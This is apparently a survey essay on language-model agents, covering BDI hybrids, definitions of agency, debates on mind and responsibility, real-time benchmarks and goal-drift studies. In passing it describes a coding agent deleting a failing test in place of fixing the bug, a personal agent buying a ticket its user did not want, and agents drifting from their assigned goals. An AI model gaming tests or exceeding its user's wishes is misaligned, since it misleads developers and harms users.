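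The hybrids differ in where they put the model. ChatBDI uses it as an interface that lets people talk to BDI agents in ordinary language. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) describes a library that lets agents written in ASTRA, a conventional agent-programming toolkit, call a language model. The model could then handle `find_cause`, which is hard to write as a rule, while the agent's program controls when to call it. NatBDI, which Bădică and colleagues discuss, goes further by stating the beliefs and plans in ordinary language and using a trained inference model to choose a plan that fits.

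Fan and Lan single out two hybrids that keep explicit control over commitments. One is a conversational agent for training child-helpline workers, in which a rule-based BDI controller surrounds the language-model components. The other, from the University of Utah, uses generated plans and builds its plan library from simulations. Fan and Lan grade both as real BDI control, but each is built for its own setting, and neither has rules for reconsideration that designers could reuse for a different task.

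There is little evidence yet on how much these combinations help. *astra-langchain4j* reports that few researchers have integrated language models into agent toolkits, and that one of the closest proposals, for a platform called JadexV, remains unimplemented. The drawbacks are clearer. Somebody has to write the goals, conditions and plans, as with the Procedural Reasoning System, or check them if a model writes them. The model can also mistranslate instructions. If a developer says "leave the tests alone unless one is clearly wrong" and the model turns this into a belief that the agent may not edit tests, the interpreter will block edits even to a test that is clearly wrong.

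Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, think that designers are wrong to do without explicit structures for beliefs and intentions. They repeat Ricci and colleagues' charge of "eliminativism", which is that builders of language-model agents treat beliefs and intentions as concepts they no longer need because the model performs well without them. Agiollo and Omicini accept that the performance is remarkable, and that the omission may do no harm in a simple system. Their objection is about engineering. A developer who wants to know why a BDI agent edited a file can look up the intention, the plan and the beliefs that satisfied the plan's conditions. With the basic loop, the developer has a complete transcript of what the agent did, but has to infer its reasons from whatever the model wrote.

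## Do language-model agents meet the definitions of an autonomous agent?

Most definitions of an agent set conditions on how a system deals with its environment and don't mention beliefs, plans or intentions. We can therefore apply them to language-model systems without first deciding how engineers should build those systems.

The answer depends on the system. In the simplest case, a model receives one prompt, such as a paragraph to translate, and answers it. A chat assistant without tools holds a longer conversation. A coding agent may work for hours on a task like the calendar program. A personal agent keeps running and can act unprompted, for example by answering email or making purchases through accounts its user has connected.

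The conditions in this table come from Wooldridge and Jennings and from Franklin and Graesser:

| Condition | One prompt | Chat assistant | Coding agent | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senses and acts on its environment by itself | No: text in, text out | Only through the user | Yes: it reads and edits files | Yes: it reads and sends email |
| Its output affects what it senses later | No | Yes, through the user's replies | Yes: its edits change the test results | Yes: its emails bring answers |
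| Keeps running over time | No | Only while it writes each reply | Until the task ends | Until the user turns it off |
| Takes the initiative | No | A little: it can ask questions | Yes, within the task | Yes, and it can start new tasks |
| Pursues its own agenda | Only if a given goal counts | Only if a given goal counts | Only if a given goal counts | Only if a given goal counts |

(Reactivity is missing because it depends on how fast the environment changes as well as on the system.)

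A model that answers a single prompt doesn't qualify as an autonomous agent, mainly because its output doesn't affect what it senses later. This assumes that the text it is writing isn't part of its environment. A language model takes everything it has written so far as input before it adds the next token, so in a 500-token answer its output becomes its input 499 times. It seems better to count this text as the model's internal state, because nothing else normally changes it while the model is writing. A coding agent also receives input it didn't write, such as test results showing that 10 February has become 28 February after it saved an edit.

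A chat assistant's output affects its later input, but only through the user, as MYCIN's did. Continuity is a harder condition for it to meet, because after replying it does nothing until the user writes again. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats this as a failure of even minimal autonomy, because ChatGPT starts acting only when prompted, while an animal can act without a prompt.

A coding agent also needs a request to start, but then it keeps going by itself. A personal agent starts tasks that nobody requested. A harness can produce this behaviour simply by calling the model every half hour or whenever an email arrives. IBM's 1996 news reader also ran on a timer, but a rule fixed what it did each time. When a personal agent's timer goes off, the model decides whether there is anything to do. If an airline has cancelled the user's flight, the agent might look for another one,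 which is the kind of initiative Wooldridge had in mind.

The last row gives the same answer for all four systems. If a goal given to an agent can count as its own, as it did for Franklin and Graesser's agent that only obeys George, then even the translating model has an agenda. If an agent has to originate its goals, none of the four has one. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) offers a more useful standard: the capacity to identify and initiate the plans and sub-goals needed to solve a problem, which a user often can't specify in advance. By this standard, a coding agent has a good deal of agency even though the developer supplies the goal, because it decides for itself to reproduce the bug, find the function and check the other callers. The paper adds that the features that make agency useful also make it a distinctive source of risk. For example, a personal agent looking for another flight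 might decide to buy a non-refundable ticket.

So the coding agent and the personal agent meet both definitions, if a goal given to an agent can count as its own. The chat assistant is a borderline case, and a model answering one prompt is not an agent.

### The weights, the character or the whole system?

It is less obvious what has passed the test. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) find it hard to say what "the system" is in a GPT model. The model involves an input, blocks of operations that transform it, and hardware that works the same way whatever it is processing.

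One candidate for the agent is the model's weights. They contain most of what makes one agent more capable than another, since a better model in the same harness will fix bugs that the old one missed. But when a thousand developers use the same model at once, the goal in one run may be to repair a date function and in another to delete it, so the weights have no single goal or series of percepts. People also pursue many goals at once, but a person can notice when two of them conflict, whereas no information passes between the runs. Nothing that happens in a run changes the weights, either. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains some agency by leaving himself notes and photographs.

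Another candidate is the character the model plays. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) discusses users who believe that a new being has emerged from weeks or months of conversation. They may call it "Aura" and credit it with beliefs and projects of its own. The argument for the character is that these users respond to it and make predictions about it. They expect certain replies because of what Aura is like, and they know nothing about the weights.

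The usual objection is that a character doesn't act. Shanahan and colleagues, as discussed in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), suggest treating a model's dialogue as role-play, which lets us describe its human-like performance without crediting it with human properties it lacks. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* replies that role-play isn't the same as fiction. A fictional character like Frodo can't answer a reader, but a chatbot responds to the user's words and builds on their ideas. The article therefore calls the chatbot a virtual entity and compares it to the philosopher David Chalmers's example of an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on many machines around the world but is still a real cart with real contents.

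This is a good reply on behalf of Aura, but the character matters less in a coding agent. The agent would probably fix the same test with the same tools whether a developer gave it a cheerful or curt manner.

Chalmers (2026) argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation and its memory, rather than to the model or the hardware. He compares this to the TV series *Severance*, in which office workers have separate memories for work and home. On this view, the thousand developers have a thousand agents. The thread could also outlast the model. If the provider replaces the model halfway through a long task and the new model continues from the same record, the same agent is arguably still at work, though on the weights view a different agent has taken over.

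The model together with its harness is the best candidate for meeting the conditions in the table. The model alone can't open a file, remember the previous step or run again after producing an answer. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) takes a similar view of beliefs. It treats a language agent as a model with a stored stream of memories, and the agent's beliefs are most plausibly sentences in that stream. If someone deletes one of those sentences, the agent may lose the belief even though the model's weights are unchanged.

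With this answer, it is hard to decide where the harness stops. The agent relies on its notes to choose its next action, which suggests that they are part of it, but both the agent and the developer can read and edit them like any other file. A harness can also run many tasks at once, so it makes sense to combine this answer with Chalmers's and count each run of the loop, with its own record, as one agent. The notes are still a borderline case.

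### Disputes about the word

Some of the disagreement about language-model agents is only about what to call them. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) argues that "agentic AI" is a new name for the intelligent agents that researchers defined in the 1990s. Its diagram of an agent has a box with a question mark between the sensors and the actions. Designers can fill the box with planning, image recognition or a language model, and any of these produces an agent. The table supports this argument, since a coding agent meets the 1995 definition as worded.

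Botti's main worry is that builders who think they are starting a new field may overlook what the old one produced, such as methods for automated negotiation and the standards for communication between agents that the organisation FIPA began issuing in 1996. The best reply is that the old definition is too broad to show what has changed. It covers both a thermostat and a coding agent, though only the coding agent can take an instruction in ordinary language and work out the steps. Botti could accept this, because he wants language models to have a central role and objects only to forgetting the earlier work.

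In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) points to two papers about "agents" at the same conference. One connected several language models to make medical decisions, and the other used rewards to train agents to play games such as hide and seek. We may learn little about one kind of agent from results about the other, and policymakers may write rules around a definition that researchers have already dropped.

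Bent proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment. It must pursue goals through planning in several steps. And it must keep a representation of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Simple chatbots fail, while models with tools may pass, depending on how engineers have built them. Bent then grades each agent on five dimensions, from threshold through intermediate to advanced:

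| Dimension | Robot vacuum cleaner | Language-model personal assistant | Characters in Smallville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Threshold | Intermediate | Intermediate to advanced |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Threshold | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Temporal coherence | Intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate to advanced |
| Learning and adaptation | Its weakest dimension | Threshold | Intermediate |
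| Autonomy | Intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate to advanced |

Smallville is a simulated town whose inhabitants are language models with stored memories. The personal assistant manages a calendar, books travel and makes calls, but asks its user to confirm significant decisions. Temporal coherence means keeping track of the situation and one's own past over time. The vacuum cleaner does this fairly well because it stores a map and a cleaning history.

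The ratings are only illustrations, and Bent doesn't apply the minimum requirements quite consistently. Learning isn't one of the requirements, but Bent rejects old expert systems partly because they can't learn, while accepting a vacuum cleaner that can't improve with experience. Still, a buyer would learn more from the five ratings than from the word "agent". For example, the buyer would see that the assistant and the vacuum cleaner need about the same amount of supervision but differ greatly in what they can do.

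*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* proposes a narrower meaning of "agent", closer to philosophers' use of the word, in which something is an agent if things can be "up to" it. For instance, which flight to book may be up to a personal agent if the user hasn't kept that decision for themselves.

Experiments can't show which of these definitions is correct. Botti and Bent could agree on everything a coding agent does and still disagree about whether the term applies to it. They can only argue about which use of the term causes less confusion, and surveys of readers or buyers might help answer that.

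### Disputes about behaviour

Other questions are about what the systems do, and evidence can help answer them. Dung describes a system's agency by its position on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. He doesn't assume we can always say which of two systems has more agency overall, because one may rank higher on planning and the other on efficacy.

Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else stepping in. A chat assistant has none, because it only presents text that the user has to act on. A coding agent has some efficacy, though Dung rates effects on a virtual environment below effects on the physical world. Dung also follows Russell and Norvig in requiring a system to learn if it is to have a high level of autonomy. A personal agent with fixed weights might learn through its notes, if they change how it acts. We could check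 by deleting the notes and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

Dung uses "intentionality" to mean acting for reasons. He suggests that a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. This is harder to test in a language model, because the agent can easily write a paragraph endorsing its last edit that may have nothing to do with why it made the edit.

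Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks at how a system came to behave as it does. AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, learned from pictures paired with the right answers, and its label for one picture had no effect on which picture came next. A program trained on Atari games by Q-learning had to learn that some moves earn no points immediately but make points available later. Butlin calls making such moves instrumental behaviour, and counts the game player as an agent and AlexNet as only a classifier. Both adapt their outputs to their inputs, but only the game player learned to use the effect of its outputs on its later inputs.

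By this test, a language model that has learned only to predict existing text is like AlexNet, because its predictions don't change how the text continues. A model trained by reward on whole coding tasks, however, can learn to open the right file because doing so leads to an edit that passes the tests, even though opening the file brings no reward by itself. Two coding agents might then perform the same steps, one after learning to imitate transcripts and the other after learning from reward, and only the second would clearly qualify. A user couldn't tell them apart by watching, but the developers could check how each was trained.

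Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, are more sceptical and call the apparent agency of language-model systems an "agentic facade". They use "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which so far only living things do, and "agentic" for systems that merely give the impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour. A language model works by transforming large arrays of numbers called tensors, and in their view words such as "belief" and "planning" add nothing to the mathematical description of that process.

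That last claim is true, but the words are still useful from Dennett's intentional stance, since anyone who describes a coding agent as wanting the tests to pass can predict that it will run them after its next edit. Gardner and Baulin accept that such language can be a useful heuristic. They also report the criticism that these systems lack long-term planning of their own and have no goals apart from their prompts. We can measure planning in agents that work for hours on one task. The lack of goals apart from a prompt is a weaker objection, because a delivery robot has no goals apart from its deliveries and can still complete them.

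In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring agency inside the model, separately from intelligence, through three properties. Preference rigidity is how consistently an agent keeps its preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail. They plan to train probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the model's internal activity, and then to shift that activity to strengthen or weaken the property.

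They haven't yet tested this on agents. Engineers could do so by turning down goal persistence in a coding agent and checking whether it gives up sooner on difficult bugs but still fixes easy ones just as well. A positive result would show that the probe had found something that controls persistence, but not that the goal was the agent's own in any deeper sense.

### Disputes about mind and responsibility

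Philosophers who think that language models may have minds usually mean something fairly modest, such as that the models have beliefs, desires and intentions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein split this into whether a model has internal representations and whether it has dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. Dispositions to act are easier to study in an agent than in a model answering one prompt, because an agent can act on what it has recorded. A coding agent, for example, can note which file contains a bug and then open that file.

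In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) begin with the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a printing press, that only passes on what people have written. They answer the objection that models produce new sentences by arguing that new text can inherit its meaning from old text. They find it harder to explain how a model can use a new name to refer to a new thing. A coding agent seems to do this when it writes a function, names it and mentions it in its notes an hour later. One explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to that function. On interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald find some evidence that models have such attitudes by this standard, but they don't claim that models are conscious.

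*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a similar position. It examines two strategies for debunking the idea that language models have minds and finds neither decisive. So ordinary practice gives us some reason to attribute undemanding mental states to them, such as beliefs and desires, though further evidence could overturn it. The paper recommends more caution about consciousness.

Barandiaran and Almendros think that such arguments set the standard too low. They apply Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency and argue that a language model completely fails two of them, individuality and norms of its own. Its activity doesn't keep it in existence, and it has nothing to lose if it does badly, because its standards come from the loss function that engineers used to train it. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". They admit that tools, memory and planning bring it closer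 to meeting the third condition, being the source of its activity, because the model can then change the situation it responds to next.

They also trace people's sense of agency to self-sustaining habits. An unused habit fades, but a personal agent's notes will still be there after a month of inactivity, without the agent doing anything to preserve them. This difference weakens a possible reply, that the notes form a self-sustaining pattern because they guide what the agent does and what it does adds to them.

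Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence can be tested. They point out that a model can often identify its errors when asked, but never realises it has made one unless prompted. A coding agent can find and fix its own bug after a failed test without being asked by the developer, although Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the test result acted as the prompt. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on how well a model performs, because even a model that never made a mistake would fail to sustain itself.

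Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that systems built on transformers, the design behind most language models, can't be morally responsible:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. This kind of agency constitutes the free will that matters for responsibility.
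4. Transformer-based systems lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. Therefore, they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

A state has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something for the system itself. A thermometer that reads 22 °C is about the temperature only for the people who use it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake in the way that someone does who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't. (The conclusion follows without the third premise, which mainly connects the argument to debates about free will.)

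The title refers to how a model produces text. The model might give one token a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent, and the software then draws one at random using those probabilities. Keshet is right that this randomness isn't choice, because it makes the output less predictable without making it anyone's own. But this does little to show that the model doesn't choose, because engineers can switch the randomness off and always take the most likely token, and a coding agent would still select one edit over another. If there is any choice, it lies in how the model computes the probabilities.

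The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise. Part of Keshet's support for it is that models learn only by continuing human text and never from their own samples. That describes the first stage of training, but Barandiaran and Almendros describe later stages in which a model generates its own chains of reasoning and learns from rewards for them. Keshet could answer that rewarding text doesn't make it mean anything to the model, and the evidence doesn't settle that point. Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a failing test, writes that this would be cheating, and stops. Even if they agree on everything the agent will do next, an interpretationist will take this as a sign of belief, while Keshet will take it as text that resembles one.

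Keshet also replies to interpretationists that treating a system as if it had beliefs helps us predict what it will do but doesn't show that the beliefs mean anything to the system. Dennett, in a passage that *AI Wellbeing* quotes, holds that a system we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". They disagree about what a belief is, which more transcripts won't settle.

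We can accept Keshet's conclusion and still call a personal agent an agent in Wooldridge's sense, because Wooldridge's definition doesn't mention responsibility. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy, while people remain the source of its objectives and constraints. If we call a personal agent an agentic tool, we can say that it bought a ticket its user didn't want without holding it responsible for the purchase. Keshet leaves responsibility with the designers, deployers, users and institutions involved, but the argument doesn't establish how to divide it between the user who connected a credit card and the company that let the agent use it.

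## Can language-model agents act in time when the world changes while they think?

A coding agent can usually think for ten minutes before its next edit and find its files unchanged. Developers train and test most language-model agents in environments like this, which change only after the agent answers, so the agents never have to learn what can go wrong when they think for too long. A real-time environment keeps changing while the agent thinks, and it applies a default action if the answer is late.

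Suppose the agent controls a snake in a video game, where the default action is to keep going straight. If the game advances one step every $T$ tokens and the answer takes $N$ tokens, the snake makes $\lceil N/T \rceil - 1$ default moves before the answer takes effect. With $N = 20{,}000$ and $T = 8{,}000$, that is two moves. If the snake was two squares from a wall when the agent started planning a left turn, it crashes before it can turn. The plan is only calculatively rational, meaning that it was right when the agent began to think.

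### A fast thread and a slow thread

Wen and colleagues compared agents built from two DeepSeek models in their three real-time games. The reactive agent used V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose one action per step. The planning agent used R1, which reasons at length, to write a sequence of actions. The team ran each agent 32 times per setting and scaled the scores to between 0 and 1.

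When the world moved every 8,000 tokens, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. At medium difficulty, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the interval between moves shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000. Both failures appeared in one game of Snake. The reactive agent went for the nearest food, trapped itself, and crashed three steps later. The planning agent recognised the trap, but at step 3 it was still reasoning about the state at step 1 while the snake kept moving by default.

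Wen and colleagues combined the two in an agent called AgileThinker. Its slow thread reasons continuously. Near the end of each step, its fast thread reads the latest state and whatever the slow thread has written so far, then picks an action. Older layered designs also paired fast and slow parts, but AgileThinker's fast thread can use a plan before the slow thread finishes it. AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games got harder, and from 0.90 to 0.58 as the world sped up.

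The designer has to decide how much of each step to give the fast thread. With 500 tokens, the fast thread had too little time to use the slow thread's reasoning. In 8,000-token steps, the best amount was about 5,000 tokens in the traffic game and 2,000 in the other two. Cutting R1's reasoning off at a limit worked much worse, because the cut-off answers usually contained no usable action. That agent scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the agent using V3.

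These games were slower than "real-time" suggests. DeepSeek's models took about 0.047 seconds per token, so even the fastest setting allowed about three minutes per step. In a repeat test timed by the clock, the games moved once every six minutes, which is far longer than a real driver has to avoid a car. AgileThinker still came first in all three games, scoring 0.88 in the traffic game against 0.24 for the reactive agent and 0.12 for the planner.

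### Training with the clock running

Schneider and colleagues used much faster worlds, which moved every 50 to 400 tokens. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Snake and on Frogger, in which a frog has to cross lanes of traffic. Their method has three parts. The model practises in real-time games, where a late answer means a missed move. Each new state enters its context as soon as it occurs, even halfway through a line of reasoning, so the model can change its mind before acting. And training starts slowly, at 1,600 tokens per update, then speeds up every 40 training steps out of 640. To reach 50 tokens, each change multiplies the interval by

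$$\left(\frac{50}{1600}\right)^{40/640} \approx 0.81$$

The table gives the share of the available reward that the model earned in Snake as the researchers added each part:

| Tasks and tokens per update | Synchronous training only | With real-time practice | And new states while reasoning | And gradual speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, 200 tokens | 16% | 56% | 94% | 94% |
| Familiar tasks, 100 tokens | 3% | 54% | 57% | 90% |
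| Familiar tasks, 50 tokens | 2% | 55% | 60% | 85% |
| New task, 200 tokens | 17% | 57% | 67% | 89% |
| New task, 100 tokens | 2% | 56% | 56% | 73% |
| New task, 50 tokens | 1% | 52% | 57% | 60% |

Real-time practice accounts for most of the improvement. New states helped mainly at 200 tokens, and the gradual speed-up helped most on familiar tasks at the two faster settings. Each column builds on the one to its left, so these gains might have been different if the researchers had added the parts in another order.

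At the highest pressure, the synchronously trained model lost at least 97 per cent of its reward on every task in both games. In a new Frogger task, where the frog had to cross the road and come back, every one of its games at 50 tokens ended because it acted too late, not because it chose a bad move. A model trained to answer within a fixed budget always acted on time, but 76 per cent of its games ended in a bad move. The model trained with all three techniques won 69 per cent of its games, lost 19 per cent by acting too late and lost 12 per cent by choosing badly.

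AgileThinker did poorly here, earning an average of only 18 per cent of the reward on new tasks. Schneider and colleagues had built it on their synchronously trained model, which had never learned to reason under time pressure. They also blame its preset ratio of thinking to acting, because an agent should think longer when it is safe and move at once when a car is coming. The speed of the games probably mattered too, because AgileThinker's fast thread had worked best with at least 2,000 tokens, and an entire step here lasted at most 400. So this result doesn't show that AgileThinker is a bad design for a slower world with larger models.

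The gradual speed-up requires the trainer to control how fast the world moves. That is easy in a game but impossible on a road, so a robot would need to train in a good simulator.

### Asynchronous agents without extra training

Retraining may not always be necessary. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes AsyncLLM, software that runs several streams of one model at once and lets them read each other's memory as it grows. For example, one stream can watch a football match for new events while a second works out what happened and a third writes the commentary.

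If the streams exchanged text, each would have to process the others' words again. AsyncLLM avoids this with a piece of algebra. In many language models, the software marks a token's position by rotating a list of numbers, and only the difference between two positions affects the result:

$$\langle \rho(q,i),\, \rho(k,j) \rangle = \langle \rho(q,\, i-j),\, k \rangle$$

Here $q$ represents what the current token, at position $i$, is looking for, $k$ represents a stored token at position $j$, and $\rho$ is the rotation. The software can therefore fit another stream's memory in anywhere by rotating $q$ and leaving the stored numbers alone. (Many recent models also have layers that work differently, and AsyncLLM needs a separate method for those.)

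In two scenarios from the shooter game Doom, the asynchronous agent acted much sooner than one that reasoned before every move, and it kept the benefit of reasoning. A test on 34 monitoring tasks gives clearer numbers. The agent had to find faults such as memory leaks in the logs of a running system:

| Agent | Tasks right | Forward passes | Share of the log seen before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
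| Reads everything, then answers | 21 | 8,452 | 100% |
| Reads in order, may answer early | 16 | 6,641 | 59% |
| Asynchronous | 19 | 3,837 | 55% |

The asynchronous agent saved time more than computation. Each forward pass, or run of the network, can produce a token for every active stream. The agent had about two streams active on average, so it probably generated nearly as many tokens as the agent that read everything. It was also easily distracted by unrelated problems. Without an instruction to ignore them, it spent so long reasoning about them that it fell behind the logs and got less than 10 per cent of the tasks right.

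### A shooter game measured in milliseconds

The fastest of these worlds is a multiplayer shooter game built by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*. The game and each player run separately, so nobody waits for anybody else. The researchers compared a turn-based version with versions that moved every 250 milliseconds, roughly a person's reaction time, and every 40 milliseconds. They switched off the models' extended thinking. In the cooperative level, four copies of a model collect coins while gun turrets fire at them:

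| Player | Median response time | Turn-based score | 250 ms | 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.2 seconds | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 seconds | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.2 seconds | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Rule-based bot | Almost none | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Gemini was by far the best player when the game waited for it. In real time, the game updated about 13 times at the slower setting, and about 80 times at the faster one, during the 3.2 seconds Gemini took to respond, so its target had often moved by the time it fired. Qwen, a much weaker player running on a local machine, did better than Gemini in real time, and a simple finite-state-machine bot that Wang and colleagues wrote did better than either. This is consistent with Brooks's argument that agents can act well by reacting directly to what they sense.

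Scores in the competitive levels are harder to interpret because they depend on the opponents. Some weak models and a bot that moved at random scored slightly higher in real time than in turn-based play because their stronger opponents had slowed down.

Wang and colleagues also tried two ways to make the agents smarter. One put a single model in charge of all four players, and the other gave each agent a memory and several steps of reasoning. Both helped Gemini when the game waited for its responses, but they raised its median response time to 4.9 and 5.9 seconds, and the benefit disappeared at 40 milliseconds. The second method still helped a small Qwen model at 250 milliseconds, since its response time rose only to about 0.2 seconds.

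### Deadlines and changing facts in office tasks

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents on tasks many people want them to do, such as managing email and calendars, in a simulated smartphone where the clock runs while the model thinks. In one task, the agent has to message the colleagues its user is meeting and ask who will order a cab. If nobody answers within three minutes, the agent should order one itself.

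GPT-5 had the best overall score of the models tested, 42.1 per cent, but the more it reasoned, the worse it did on tasks with deadlines:

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Long sequences of actions | Tasks with deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

When the researchers stopped the clock while the model was thinking, the high-effort version's score on the deadline tasks rose from 0 to 34.4 per cent. It could therefore solve at least a third of them, but ran out of time when the clock was running. Some of the other tasks required several actions at almost the same moment, which isn't possible in a harness that makes one tool call at a time.

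Those are 2025 models. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports Gaia2 scores for newer but lighter ones. An ordinary agent loop with Gemini-3-Flash completed 25 per cent of the deadline tasks. The paper's own system, in which a lead agent delegates to helpers, completed 37.5 per cent with the same model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash it completed 28.1 per cent, no better than the ordinary loop, although its average over four kinds of task was higher, at 55.5 per cent against 44.5. These scores rise in steps of about three points, which suggests there were only 32 tasks of each kind, so they aren't directly comparable with the original results.

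The helpers in this system can stop at any point and ask the lead agent for a new goal, more time or different tools. When the researchers took tools away at random, the system recovered in 92 per cent of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. Having the lead agent check in every few steps instead made the system more adaptable, but interrupted the work and could lower overall success. Kinny and Georgeff found something similar in their grid world, where agents that replanned when the target vanished did better than agents that replanned more often.

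An agent can also fail to adapt when it is under no time pressure. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets 227 tasks in which a change partway through spoils the obvious plan, such as a flight's price rising while the agent is buying the cheapest ticket. The best model, Claude-4.6-Opus, completed 35.39 per cent of the tasks. Some models kept retrying a route after it had closed, while others mistook a legal restriction for a technical fault. In other cases, a model found a workable response but never checked that it met all the task's requirements. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 27.17 per cent after training on examples with these mistakes edited out, followed by reinforcement learning. That put it ahead of many larger open models but still behind the best.

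In *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025), an agent plans trips using tools that each have a price, and should find the cheapest sequence of calls. On the longest tasks, GPT-5 found exactly the right sequence 74.79 per cent of the time when nothing changed, but only 34.91 per cent of the time in the hardest setting with changing prices. An agent that books the right trip but pays slightly too much gets no credit on this measure.

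Price changes hurt the models more than withdrawing a tool did, even though withdrawing a tool altered the cheapest sequence more. The environment announced when a tool became unavailable but didn't announce price changes. Qian and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models had trouble both noticing the price changes and replanning.

### Do these results apply to the strongest models?

None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. The scores on STT-Arena and CostBench are probably the most out of date, because those tests don't limit how long a model can think. A model that reasons better and pays closer attention to tool results should do better on both, even if it is no faster.

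Better reasoning doesn't by itself make an answer arrive sooner. At the speed of the DeepSeek models, an agent can write only five tokens in 250 milliseconds. Faster hardware would raise that number, and a stronger model may need fewer tokens to reach the same decision. But developers have often made models stronger by having them reason for longer, which can make them miss deadlines, as GPT-5's results on Gaia2 show.

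The training results come from one small model in two simple games. They probably apply to larger models in one respect, since training only in environments that pause while the model thinks also gives a larger model no reason to learn when to stop thinking. A larger model might, however, be able to follow an instruction to hurry, which would make special training less important. Wen and colleagues found that methods for making R1 take its token budget into account changed the length of its reasoning only slightly, though newer models may respond better.

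How much a model's thinking time matters depends on the job. It hardly matters for a coding agent working alone. A personal agent that answers in a few seconds is fast enough for most email, though it should check the price again before it buys a ticket. A robot in traffic would need a fast controller underneath even a much better model, because it has to brake in less time than the model takes to write a sentence.

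## Do language-model agents hold to their goals and drop them at the right time?

An agent with enough time can still fail its user. It may lose track of the goal, for example by drifting into work the user had ruled out. It may keep pursuing a goal that is already achieved or impossible. Or it may pursue a substitute goal, as when a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug.

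### Losing the goal

Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from its original objective "goal drift". Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. The agent's standing instructions gave it one goal, such as maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. News articles and emails from colleagues then argued for the other goal, without ever ordering the agent to change. The score for drift is

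$$GD = \phi_{baseline} - \phi_{pressure}$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the agent's budget that it invests in line with its goal. An agent that invests 80 per cent this way when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure scores 0.2.

All four of the 2024 models tested drifted to some extent. When the goal was profit and the instructions merely stated it, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent to completely ignore emissions greatly reduced drift. In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit as a means to their original goal of cutting emissions, then return to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal even after 64 rounds and over 90,000 tokens, and its only lapse was failing to sell a few of the old stocks.

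Agents may drift because they copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though Arike and colleagues consider the evidence only suggestive. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking rounds with filler of the same length, most agents drifted much less, so the length of the record doesn't seem to be the main cause. When they kept the rounds but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies.

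*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models resist pressure better in the same simulation. Apart from GPT-4o mini, every model tested showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several carried on drifting. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests. This is a practical problem wherever one model continues another's work, because the second model can inherit the first one's mistakes.

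Copying the record can also make an agent keep to an old goal when the record fits that goal better than the new one. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the standing instructions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched.

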